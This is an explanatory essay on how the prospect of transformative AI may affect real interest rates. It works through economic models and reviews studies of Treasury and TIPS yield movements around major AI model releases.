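AGI would give companies many new projects to invest in. In a March 2024 column, the economist Tyler Cowen compared its arrival to billions of potential workers joining the world economy at about the same time. He thought it could raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. Saving would probably not keep up at first, partly because ageing societies are spending their wealth, so real interest rates would rise.

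Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote speech at the Bank of England, gives a formula for the natural rate of interest once AI runs most of the economy:

r* = A − δ.

Today, companies that keep buying machines eventually run short of people to operate them, so each new machine earns less than the last. If AI and robots do the work, the return stops falling. It stays at A − δ, where A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year and δ is the part of that dollar that wears out. Suppose $100 of machines builds $35 of new machines a year while $5 of the old ones wears out. The owner gains 30%. Anyone who could borrow at 10% would borrow to build more machines, which would push the interest rate up until it reached 30%. If owners reinvest nearly everything, the AI-run economy also grows at about 30%, so the interest rate tracks its growth.

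Korinek also expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling if AI stays aligned with human aims, and this could keep bond yields much lower. Inflation-linked bonds pay in terms of what consumers buy, which includes land, personal care and other things that machines can't easily multiply. If an owner has 30% more machines after a year, but each machine buys 20% less of what consumers want, the real return is

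1.30 × 0.80 − 1 = 4%.

An AI economy could grow explosively while the real interest rate stayed close to today's. For yields to rise as much as Chow and colleagues expect, AI has to produce far more of what people want to consume, not just more machines.

Before AGI arrives, demand for capital comes from construction, such as technology companies' spending on data centres. Yet Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that total US private investment, about $5.5 trillion, has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has shrunk relative to the economy. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, would have expected an opportunity as great as AI to increase total investment.

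AI could have raised interest rates even if total investment is flat. If the supply of savings were fixed, data centre developers could invest more only by outbidding home builders for funds, which would raise rates without raising total investment. But high rates set to fight inflation would also have discouraged home building, so we can't tell from the investment figures whether AI has raised rates.

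Companies finance much of this construction by borrowing, which may affect some bonds more than others. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, point out that AI companies issue long-term bonds, which adds to the long-term debt that investors have to absorb. According to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), this raises Treasury yields most if investors see these bonds and Treasuries as close substitutes. Since autumn 2025, yields on many large technology companies' bonds have risen relative to Treasury yields, which suggests that investors now see the two as less similar.

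Good news about AI can reduce investment for a while. A company that expects much better chips next year may put off buying this year's, since it can't get its money back once it has built the data centre. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2007 model by Raj Chetty in which this kind of waiting lowers interest rates.

### A race to own the AI workforce

In the 2025 model by Maresca, people save more because they expect AI, and interest rates rise anyway. When transformative AI arrives in this model, it takes over all human work, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's portion depends on how much capital it owns on that day:

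household's AI labour ∝ (household's capital ÷ average capital)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with twice the average capital gets twice as much as an average household, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. The total is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

Expecting transformative AI raises interest rates if households with more capital will receive more AI labour. Suppose a household owns $100,000 of capital, and the AI labour it would receive is worth $400,000 to it today. Another $1,000 of capital would bring it 1% more AI labour, worth $4,000. If there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, the expected value of that extra labour is $80, or 8% of the $1,000. The capital also earns 2% in ordinary production. The household will therefore lend the $1,000 only at an interest rate of about 10%, because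 lending it means giving up both the production return and the chance of extra AI labour.

Everyone makes the same calculation, so everyone saves more and nobody gains wealth relative to anyone else. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. As capital accumulates, its return in production falls, but the interest rate stays high.

The table shows the model's interest rates in the first year, which depend on when households expect AI to arrive. One set of arrival dates is based on Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus forecasts. In the model, productivity grows by 30% a year once AI arrives.

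| Source of AI forecast | How much wealth matters (λ) | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without a race, the prospect of AI barely affects the one-year rate, because AI probably won't arrive within a year, but a race at least triples that rate. If investors were in such a race, the effect would be as clear in short-term real rates as in long-term ones, and no US real yield in 2026 was close to 10%.

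The model also predicts that households save around 80% of economic output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Horwich reports that Americans' personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI became widely known and is close to a historic low.

A more basic problem is the assumption that capital counts in the race for AI labour but bonds don't. If $1,000 of Treasury bonds secured as much AI labour as $1,000 of machines, nobody would demand extra interest for holding the bonds, and the extra saving would push the interest rate down. Whether bonds would count in practice depends on whether their owners could still exchange them for a stake in AI at a reasonable price once it arrived.

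### Savers who expect to lose their wages

Maresca (2026) gets the opposite result by dropping the assumption that everyone is alike. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while growth rises from 2% to 11% and the equity premium from 6% to more than 20%.

According to the paper, as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers who live on their wages and have no access to risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power." They put their savings into safe assets, so borrowers no longer have to offer much interest to attract money.

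The Ramsey rule still works in such a world, but the growth that matters is that of the people who buy safe bonds. Suppose they are 1% impatient, σ is 1, and they expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year. They will lend at

1% + 1 × (−1%) = 0%,

however fast the economy as a whole is growing.

Shareholders could borrow from these workers at almost no interest and buy more shares in AI companies. If enough of them did, the safe rate would rise again. In such models, they hold back because borrowing would add to the large risks they already bear, and the equity premium of over 20% is the extra return they require for bearing those risks. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* supports part of this account with a model without AI. In that model, as company ownership becomes more concentrated, the owners' consumption becomes more volatile and real interest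 rates fall, much as they did in the United States over recent decades.

A premium that high would also hold down share prices. If the safe rate starts at 3%, investors require a return of 9% on shares, and with growth of 2% the dividend yield is 7%. If the required return rises to 20% and growth to 11%, the dividend yield rises to 9%. Shares would then be cheaper relative to their dividends, even though the economy was growing more than five times as fast. Share prices could still rise if companies paid shareholders much of what they used to spend on wages.

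Workers' average income falls in a fast-growing economy only if AI takes over most paid work. If wages now make up 60% of output and the economy grows by 11% a year for ten years, total wages shrink only if their share drops below 21%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) examines an increase in automation that would lower the European Union's labour share by 8 to 10 percentage points, and cites an earlier estimate that labour's share of companies' output worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012. Automation on that scale would leave the average worker better off if growth were near 11%. Individual workers might still save more because they wouldn't know who would lose their job.

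Workers can save only while they earn wages. Once they lose their jobs, they have to spend their savings, which pushes rates up again unless other people save more. Saving by workers therefore most plausibly lowers rates in the years before mass automation.

The effect of AI on rates also depends on what shareholders do with their gains. In Caballero's model of an AI boom, rich owners save an ever larger part of their income, which eventually lowers rates. In the short run, gains on shares have probably raised rates a little by increasing consumption. McKay estimates that Americans spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth. The S&P 500 rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, which by McKay's estimate adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year.

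Maresca describes the two models as the ends of the theoretical range. In both, people save more as they come to expect transformative AI, but the savings go into different assets. In the 2025 model, savers want capital and hold bonds only if the interest rate is high enough. In the 2026 model, many savers can buy only safe assets.

### Disasters that people survive

Fear of a disaster that people survive, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a collapse in employment, also lowers interest rates. If there is a chance p each year of losing a fraction b of one's consumption, the safe rate changes by roughly

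−p × [(1 − b)^(−σ) − 1].

The term (1 − b)^(−σ) is the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to its value before. If σ is 2 and consumption falls by half, a dollar becomes four times as valuable. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of a 1% annual chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose a quarter of their consumption | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
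| People lose half of their consumption | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |
| Extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With σ at 2, a 1% chance of losing half of one's consumption cancels the effect of a 3% chance of extinction, so an investor could be very worried about AI and still accept an ordinary yield. This assumes the bond pays in full after the disaster. If people expect the government to repay only half of what it owes, the three-point fall in the middle column shrinks to one point.

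The bond manager PIMCO thinks fear of job loss is a likely reason AI would lower interest rates. It contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when incomes rose widely and estimates of the natural rate rose too. PIMCO's clients own bonds, which would gain value if rates fell.

The low US saving rate counts against this explanation for now, as it does against a race to own AI. But it is weak evidence about long-term yields, because ordinary households can keep spending while pension funds and foreign investors buy safe bonds out of caution.

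Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty explain very little of how yields respond to new AI models. Their calculation assumes that uncertainty about future consumption follows a bell curve, in which huge losses are extremely rare, so it can't rule out that investors were buying protection against a disaster.

### Goods that do not exist yet

An extra dollar may stay valuable to people who are much richer if AI gives them better things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes the writer Nicholas Decker, who uses the example of television. If a set gets much better but its price stays the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment. People should then want to save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

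This conclusion needs a further condition. Better goods make a dollar go further, but people who already enjoy very good things also gain less from having more of them. If goods become q times as good, and people value better goods just as they would value more goods, the value of an extra dollar changes by a factor of

q^(1 − σ).

When goods improve, a future dollar buys something better, but people who are already better off gain less from each improvement. The net effect depends on σ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If goods become twice as good and σ is 0.5, a future dollar becomes 41% more valuable, so people save more, as Decker says, which pushes interest rates down. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel. If σ is 2, a future dollar loses half its value and interest rates rise.

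The improvement must also be one that inflation figures don't capture. Statisticians may treat a television that is twice as good as if it cost half as much. Measured prices then fall, inflation-linked bonds pay out fewer dollars, and the ordinary Ramsey rule applies again.

Entirely new kinds of goods make a stronger case. Andrews and Farboodi point to models by Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024) in which the variety of goods keeps growing. In a simple version, people spread their spending evenly over all the goods that exist, and they tire of each one separately. If the number of goods grows at rate n, the Ramsey rule becomes

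r = ρ + σ(g − n).

If ρ is 1%, σ is 1, consumption grows by 30% a year and variety grows by 28%, the real interest rate is 3%, the same as in an economy that grows by 2% a year with no new products. New products such as a cure for ageing could have this effect, since even a very rich person might give up a great deal today to afford one later.

Past growth also brought new goods, such as television, yet Chow and colleagues found that real rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Their estimates therefore already include the usual effect of new goods. Those who expect AI to leave rates flat have to argue that AI-driven growth will consist of new goods much more than past growth did. That is possible for medicine, but less likely for AI that mainly makes existing goods and services cheaper.

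### How faster growth could make government debt safer

The explanations so far treat government bonds as safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors see some risk in US government debt and that AI could reduce it. Taxes have to cover the government's spending and eventually its debts, so its bonds are worth more when investors expect larger budget surpluses before interest payments.

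Faster growth increases tax revenue almost automatically, while much federal spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides each year. Kung and colleagues cite estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, the official budget forecaster. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care for the old. Faster growth would have the opposite effect.

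A small change in growth can therefore change the surplus a great deal. For example, a government that collects $100 and spends $98 before interest has a surplus of $2. If the economy becomes 1% larger, revenue rises by slightly more than 1%, to about $101.07, because higher incomes push some people into higher tax brackets. Spending rises by only about nine cents, so the surplus grows by almost half, to $2.98. Without the effect of tax brackets it would still reach $2.91, so nearly all of the gain comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy.

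Kung and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thirty years of CBO forecasts:

| Extra productivity growth per year | Rise in the value of US government debt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1.3 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $6.5 trillion |

The debt was worth about $32 trillion, so the gain in the first row is 4%. They estimate that nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced this in, though the figure in the notes to the same post is 101. With half a percentage point of extra growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of the 172% the CBO expects.

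These estimates already account for growth raising interest rates. If real rates didn't rise with growth, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would be worth $2.5 trillion. The higher rates that Chow and colleagues predict therefore cancel about half of the fiscal gain, and the net effect still favors bonds.

The calculation is much less convincing for transformative AI. In the model, one extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%. But a bondholder is owed a fixed sum, however large the surplus becomes. Growth can make repayment more certain, and it can make the dollars worth more by lowering inflation. Once investors are confident of both, any further surplus benefits taxpayers or the people who receive government spending.

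The fiscal effect can therefore remove only the extra yield that investors now demand for inflation and budget risk, which might be a percentage point or two. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, growth of 30% would raise real rates by 28 points. Kung and colleagues offer a good reason for yields to fall when investors expect AI to add a few tenths of a point to growth, but not for yields to stay the same or fall when investors expect explosive growth.

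Even a modest gain may never reach bondholders. Kung and colleagues note that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Automation might also weaken the link between growth and revenue, because governments often tax wages more heavily than profits. If wages are taxed at 30% and other income at 15%, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% reduces the ratio of revenue to GDP by about 6%. Making up for that would take roughly 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, not counting any help for people who lost their jobs.

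### Testing the fiscal explanation

Kung and colleagues wanted to explain why Treasury yields had fallen around releases of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi tested their explanation with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI made US debt safer, insurance against a US default should become cheaper on good news about AI. The price of five-year insurance showed no strong pattern around the releases.

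Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the gap between corporate and government bond yields. If government bonds became safer and corporate bonds did not, government yields should fall more and the gap should widen. The gap narrowed slightly around releases that suggested faster progress, though this could easily be chance. It widened around releases that suggested slower progress. The researchers caution that AI news can also change how risky companies seem, which could hide a change in the government's risk.

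The insurance test is weaker than it looks, because the US government borrows in its own currency. Investors who worry about its budget mostly fear inflation or falling bond prices, not a missed payment. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes research on days between 1997 and 2022 with important news about future deficits. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by a combined 4.33 percentage points on those days, but the price of default insurance showed no systematic change. Lustig helped develop the fiscal explanation and did the research with colleagues, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, if bad budget news doesn't raise the price of this insurance, there is little reason to expect good budget news to lower it.

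The corporate bond test has a similar problem. Based on past reactions to budget news, Kung and colleagues divide the predicted fall in yields into three parts:

- **Lower expected inflation:** about 39%.
- **A lower term premium,** the extra return investors demand for the risks of holding long bonds: about 44%.
- **A higher convenience yield,** the interest investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell: about 17%.

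Lower inflation and a lower term premium would reduce corporate yields too, so only the third part should widen the gap between corporate and government bonds. Kung and colleagues report that the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days around AI releases. Seventeen percent of that is about 1.5 basis points, which is too little to detect reliably in a few dozen releases.

The pattern across maturities is harder to reconcile with their account. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities when news pointed to faster progress. A bond that matures in two years depends little on the state of the budget in the 2040s, and its inflation protection removes much of the remaining risk, so better public finances should have lowered long-term yields more than short-term ones.

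PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. This fits the explanation that investors expect AI to improve public finances, but the term premium would also fall if frightened investors wanted more safe long-term bonds. Comparing countries would better distinguish the two explanations. Better public finances should matter most where governments owe a lot, so US yields should fall relative to those of a government with little debt, whereas fear of losing one's job to AI would lower yields in both countries.

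### Which predictions survive extinction

If investors are certain that AI will cause human extinction, the mechanisms that lower interest rates no longer apply. Workers saving for the years after automation, people waiting for a cure for ageing, and bondholders who welcome a budget surplus all have to be alive to benefit. Yields on bonds maturing after AI's arrival should then rise, as Chow and colleagues argue.

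A risk of human extinction would make lenders less willing to lend, but it would affect demand for capital less. A company that borrows to build a data centre repays the loan and earns the profits only if people survive, so it can still gain from borrowing at the same rate.

If investors think extinction is possible but not certain, the effects of the other mechanisms shrink in proportion to the chance of survival. In the example of the race to own AI, the chance of winning AI labour was worth 8% a year. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, that falls to 4%. The risk of extinction adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate, since AI has a 2% chance of arriving next year. In that model, greater fear of extinction would lower the short-term rate, though the rate would still be higher than if nobody expected AI.

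Andrews and Farboodi show that the chance of money becoming worthless, as it would in an extinction, does not affect the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date. If investors came to see a 10% chance of extinction before 2046 and changed no other belief, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds maturing that year would both lose 10% of their value. A change in the ratio between their prices would show that investors had also revised their views about what would happen if people survived.

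### Telling the mechanisms apart

Two mechanisms can move safe yields in the same direction but the equity premium in opposite directions, so the premium helps distinguish them. In the table, "unclear" means the result depends on further assumptions, such as how much risk AI adds or who receives the profits.

| Mechanism | Safe real yields | Share prices | Equity premium | Observation that would point to it |
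|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared growth | Up | Unclear | Unclear | Long-term yields rise in many countries as growth forecasts rise |
| Demand for capital | Up | Up for companies that supply the boom, down for many others | Unclear | Total investment and borrowing rise relative to GDP |
| Race to own AI | Up, even for one-year loans | Up relative to bonds | Down | People save more while short-term real rates rise |
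| Bondholders lose wages | Down | Unclear | Up | People without shares save more, and safe yields fall as growth forecasts rise |
| Rich owners save their gains | Down in the long run | Up | Unclear | Saving rises mainly among the rich |
| Disasters that people survive | Down | Down, except for shares that pay off in a disaster | Up | Saving and the price of insurance against a market crash both rise |
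| New goods | Little change | Up | Unclear | Growth forecasts rise without yields, and spending shifts to new products |
| Safer government debt | Down, and nominal yields fall further | Little direct effect | Up, measured against Treasuries | US yields fall relative to those of governments with little debt |
| Extinction | Up | Down | No change if people survive | All assets that pay on the same date lose the same percentage |

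## What bond prices do when new AI models are released

Many things besides AI affect the level of bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields change when new models are released. In the July 2026 version of their paper, yields fall around releases and stay lower for weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, news that explosive growth or extinction will come sooner should raise yields instead.

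### Thirty release dates

The study covers major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four developers because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. The 31 releases fall on 30 dates because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

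Each model release gives investors some idea of how fast AI is improving, and it is less tied to company finances than an earnings report is. But some people see a model before the public does. The evaluator METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days early. The researchers therefore start measuring either 15 or 30 trading days before each release (about three or six weeks) and continue for the same length of time after it.

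The analysis uses yields on ordinary US Treasury bonds with maturities of one to thirty years, and on TIPS with maturities of two to twenty years. Treasury yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than 10 basis points from their level thirty trading days before a release, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity by about 1%.

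Kung and colleagues also found declines around releases, as did Christensen and Rudebusch. Their results are a useful check on the calculations but not independent evidence, because they come from the same bond market in much the same years.

### Separating releases that overlap

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. A simple average would count the change in yields on 6 August once for each model. To avoid this, Andrews and Farboodi adopted a regression from Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*:

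change in yield on day t = sum of a(j) over all nearby releases + noise.

Here j is the number of trading days from a release to day t, and a(j) is the typical change in yields at that distance. For 6 August, which fell one day after one release and one day before another, the regression adds a(1) and a(−1), plus the effects of any other nearby releases. The estimated values of a(j) are the ones that best fit all the days together. Their sum over the window is the total change in yields around a typical release.

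This solution works if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and the researchers call the solution imperfect. With the longer windows, a typical trading day in 2025 falls within the windows of nearly four releases, which leaves hardly any ordinary days for comparison.

### Testing for luck

Thirty dates is a small sample for something as volatile as a bond yield. Suppose a yield moves 6 basis points on a typical day, up or down at random. After sixty trading days, it will typically be about 46 basis points from where it started. The average change over thirty separate periods of this length would typically be 8 or 9 basis points away from zero, so an average fall of just over 10 could easily be due to chance.

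Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to check whether luck could explain their result. In one, a permutation test, they replace the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeat the calculation 5,000 times. If few of the random sets produce a change as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, but one company may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one.

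The time-shift test allows for such races by keeping the real spacing between release dates and shifting the yield data relative to them, by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If AI news moved yields, the true alignment should stand out from the shifted ones. The test assumes that yields behave much the same way throughout the period. It also requires a lot of data after the last release, so the researchers had to leave out eight of the thirty dates.

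Because the analysis covers twelve bond series, one may look unusual by chance. The table therefore gives corrected p-values, which compare the most extreme change in any of the series with the most extreme changes in the false data. A p-value of 0.05 means that a result at least as extreme would occur 5% of the time if releases had no connection with yields.

| Releases | Permutation test, ±15 days | Permutation test, ±30 days | Time-shift test, ±15 days | Time-shift test, ±30 days |
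|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is fairly good in the short windows and weak in the long ones. Reporting the better of two windows also requires doubling its p-value, from 0.039 to 0.078. The results for individual bonds look stronger, with an uncorrected permutation-test p-value below 0.01 for the ten-year Treasury bond in the short window.

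It is harder to explain why yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is earlier than METR got access to GPT-4.5. Björkegren notes that on a site where people bet on when OpenAI would release GPT-5, the odds started to rise only four days beforehand, although hints about the model's quality had been circulating for months. Leaks could explain an early fall in yields, but so could unrelated news that happened to come out before the release.

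### Faster and slower progress

A new model can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about progress from bad. The forecasts were for when a single AI system would pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on several tests of knowledge. They labelled a release "faster" if the median forecast moved closer to the present between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and "slower" if the forecast moved further away.

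Yields fell around the 17 faster releases and did not change significantly around the 13 slower ones. This does not prove that the two groups differ, because a real effect is easier to miss with only 13 dates. The researchers also ranked all the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 in the short windows, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yields tended to fall more when a release made the expected arrival of AGI earlier by a larger amount. In the long windows the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

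The short-window correlation is the best evidence in the paper that AI news moved bonds, since an unrelated fall in yields would not be expected to line up with changes in AGI forecasts. But the test treats the thirty releases as independent observations, and many are not. OpenAI, xAI and Google released models on 12, 17 and 18 November 2025. Their windows cover almost the same days, so all three have nearly the same changes in forecasts and yields. There are therefore fewer than thirty independent observations, and the p-values are probably too low.

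Another puzzle is that yields did not rise around slower releases, as they should if signs of faster progress lower yields and signs of slower progress raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the slower releases brought some good news. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. However, that probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so it has had little room to rise. The averages therefore come almost entirely from the first few releases and can't explain why yields did not rise around slower releases in 2025.

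### What else was happening

OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying Treasury bonds. Three of the dates fall between 3 November and 6 December 2023, during one of the strongest bond rallies in years, as investors came to expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs.

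The permutation test makes some allowance for such coincidences, because random dates in 2023 can also land in the rally. Andrews and Farboodi ran several further checks, using ordinary Treasury bonds:

- **Leaving dates out.** Without any one date, the results are similar. Without certain sets of two or three, yields still fall around faster releases, but the decline is no longer statistically significant.
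- **Controlling for other news.** They adjusted for surprises in US economic data, expected volatility in the stock market and the tone of economic news. The decline around faster releases remained significant at longer maturities.
- **Comparing with other events.** They drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions. The decline around faster releases still stood out for long bonds, so companies' timing their releases around one of these events would not explain it.
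- **Splitting the period.** Yields fell around faster releases in each of three periods: up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. Around slower releases, they fell in some periods and rose in others.

These checks make it unlikely that one unusual week produced the result. They can't rule out a run of unrelated news, because an index of economic surprises would not capture changes in the outlook for wars, tariffs or government debt.

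### No clear response from shares

Shares in AI companies should respond to AI news at least as strongly as government bonds do. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly followed their usual paths around both faster and slower releases, apart from brief departures early in the window.

This is not surprising for the S&P 500, because lower interest rates and lower expected growth would push share prices in opposite directions. Nvidia's result is harder to explain, because faster progress in AI and lower interest rates should both raise its share price. Still, the test could easily miss a moderate gain. If the shares move 3% on a typical day, the average return over thirty separate sixty-day periods would typically be about 4% away from zero by chance alone. Investors might also have expected strong models and bought the shares months earlier, but then it is unclear why bondholders would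 have waited.

### Testing whether investors expect money to become worthless

Yields could fall because investors became less worried that extinction or extreme abundance will make money worthless by the time a bond pays. Suppose they lowered their estimate of the chance of either happening within twenty years from 10% to 8%. The chance that a twenty-year bond pays off in useful money rises from 90% to 92%, so its price rises by 2.2% and its yield falls by 11 basis points.

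Such a change would not affect the ratio between the prices of an ordinary and an inflation-linked bond with the same maturity, so Andrews and Farboodi examined that ratio:

price of ordinary bond ÷ price of TIPS = [(1 + TIPS yield) ÷ (1 + ordinary yield)]^T,

where T is the number of years until both bonds pay.

The ratio rose around model releases. The rise is marginally significant for bonds that mature in nine years and becomes clearer at longer maturities. Ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the long run. A change in the chance of extinction or abundance therefore can't explain all of the movement in yields.

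A lower chance that money becomes worthless could still explain part of the fall in yields, and perhaps all of the fall in real yields. Suppose the yield on an ordinary twenty-year bond falls by 11 basis points and the TIPS yield falls by 6. The ratio of the ordinary bond's price to the TIPS price rises by about 1%, and lower expected inflation can account for the extra 5 basis points. But a lower chance that money becomes worthless could account for the 6 basis points that both bonds share. The ratio test can't exclude this, because expected inflation also affects the ratio.

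### How much investors would have to change their minds

To translate the fall in yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which everyone can insure against every risk. They look at the real rates that TIPS prices imply for lending that starts ten years from now, since AI may take that long to affect growth. In the notation of the Ramsey rule,

change in real rate = change in δ + σ × change in g,

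where δ is the annual chance that money becomes worthless and g is the expected growth of consumption. Compared with other dates, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release. With σ at 2, investors must have done one of the following, or some mixture of the two:

| What investors changed their minds about | Change per release | Total over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
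| Expected growth of consumption | −0.049 points a year | −1.47 points |
| Annual chance of an extreme outcome | −0.098 points | −2.93 points |

These are large changes. If investors had expected consumption to grow by 2% a year, a fall of 1.47 points would leave growth of about 0.5%. A fall of 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome means that the chance was at least 2.93% before, which amounts to 59% over thirty years. The figures are somewhat less implausible than they look, because they measure changes relative to other dates. Investors could have become more hopeful or more worried between releases and then partly reversed themselves around each one. But that pattern would also be strange, and the many overlapping windows left few days between releases.

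The direction is also odd, because yields fell most when forecasters on Metaculus moved AGI closer. If investors were reacting to AI news, they took signs of earlier AGI to mean that growth would be slower, or that extinction and abundance were less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi doubt the estimates for similar reasons. They find the magnitudes surprisingly large and the assumptions implausible, especially that people can insure against everything. A worker can't buy insurance against losing a career to AI, for example. In models that drop this assumption, and in the fiscal explanation by Kung and colleagues, yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth.

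### How the conclusion changed

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), drew a gloomier conclusion. It examined 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors took AI's effect on growth seriously, but that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism about the direction of these effects."

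By September 2025 Andrews and Farboodi had changed the title to a question, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and switched from averages to medians, which extreme cases affect less. They still favoured lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes as the explanation, but they discussed more reasons for doubt. They also corrected the change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome from 0.132 to 0.208 points per release, because they had mistakenly calculated the July figure from a longer sample. In 2026, with more releases and different bond data, the estimate became 0.098, so it varies too much to be a good guide to what investors believe.

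The 2026 version moves this model to an appendix and leaves open whether investors became more or less optimistic. Its main claim is that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because yields on bonds not directly connected to AI moved when new models came out. This conclusion is more cautious and requires less evidence. Investors could take the possibility seriously and still consider it unlikely.

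Some readers interpreted the 2025 version differently. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract by Andrews and Farboodi and answered the question in the title with "No". MIT Sloan reported that bond prices had fallen, but prices had risen and yields had fallen. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* cited the study to support the view that AI could be good for bonds in the medium term.

The choice of releases also changed. The 2025 versions included three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the main sample in the 2026 version leaves out. The date used for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from its full release in December 2024 to its preview in September. Each choice is defensible, and adding DeepSeek and Meta to the 2026 sample gives a similar but less significant pattern. But with so few events, such choices can determine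 whether a result is statistically significant.

Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that bond yields moved by ordinary amounts around AI model releases, but fell more often than usual. They had expected unusually large movements, some up and some down. If the releases had given investors important news about the future of the economy, yields should have moved more than they do at other times.

### Closed and open models

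Björkegren repeated the analysis with more releases and found a pattern that is hard to explain as a simple response to AI progress. Almost all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren added open-weight releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI to those from DeepSeek, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models up to August 2025.

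Björkegren used windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release and estimated the effects of closed and open releases in one regression, with a constant for the general trend in yields. Relative to that trend, the thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 after open ones, a gap of 27 to 30 basis points (p < 0.01). The gap was smaller for thirty-year TIPS, at 15 to 18 basis points, and one-year yields hardly differed. When he pooled all 47 releases, the opposite movements cancelled and the overall effect was close to zero.

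The decline around closed releases has been replicated, though mostly with the same models and months of data. The rise around open releases is less certain, because Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the ordinary trend in some checks. The difference between open and closed releases usually remained.

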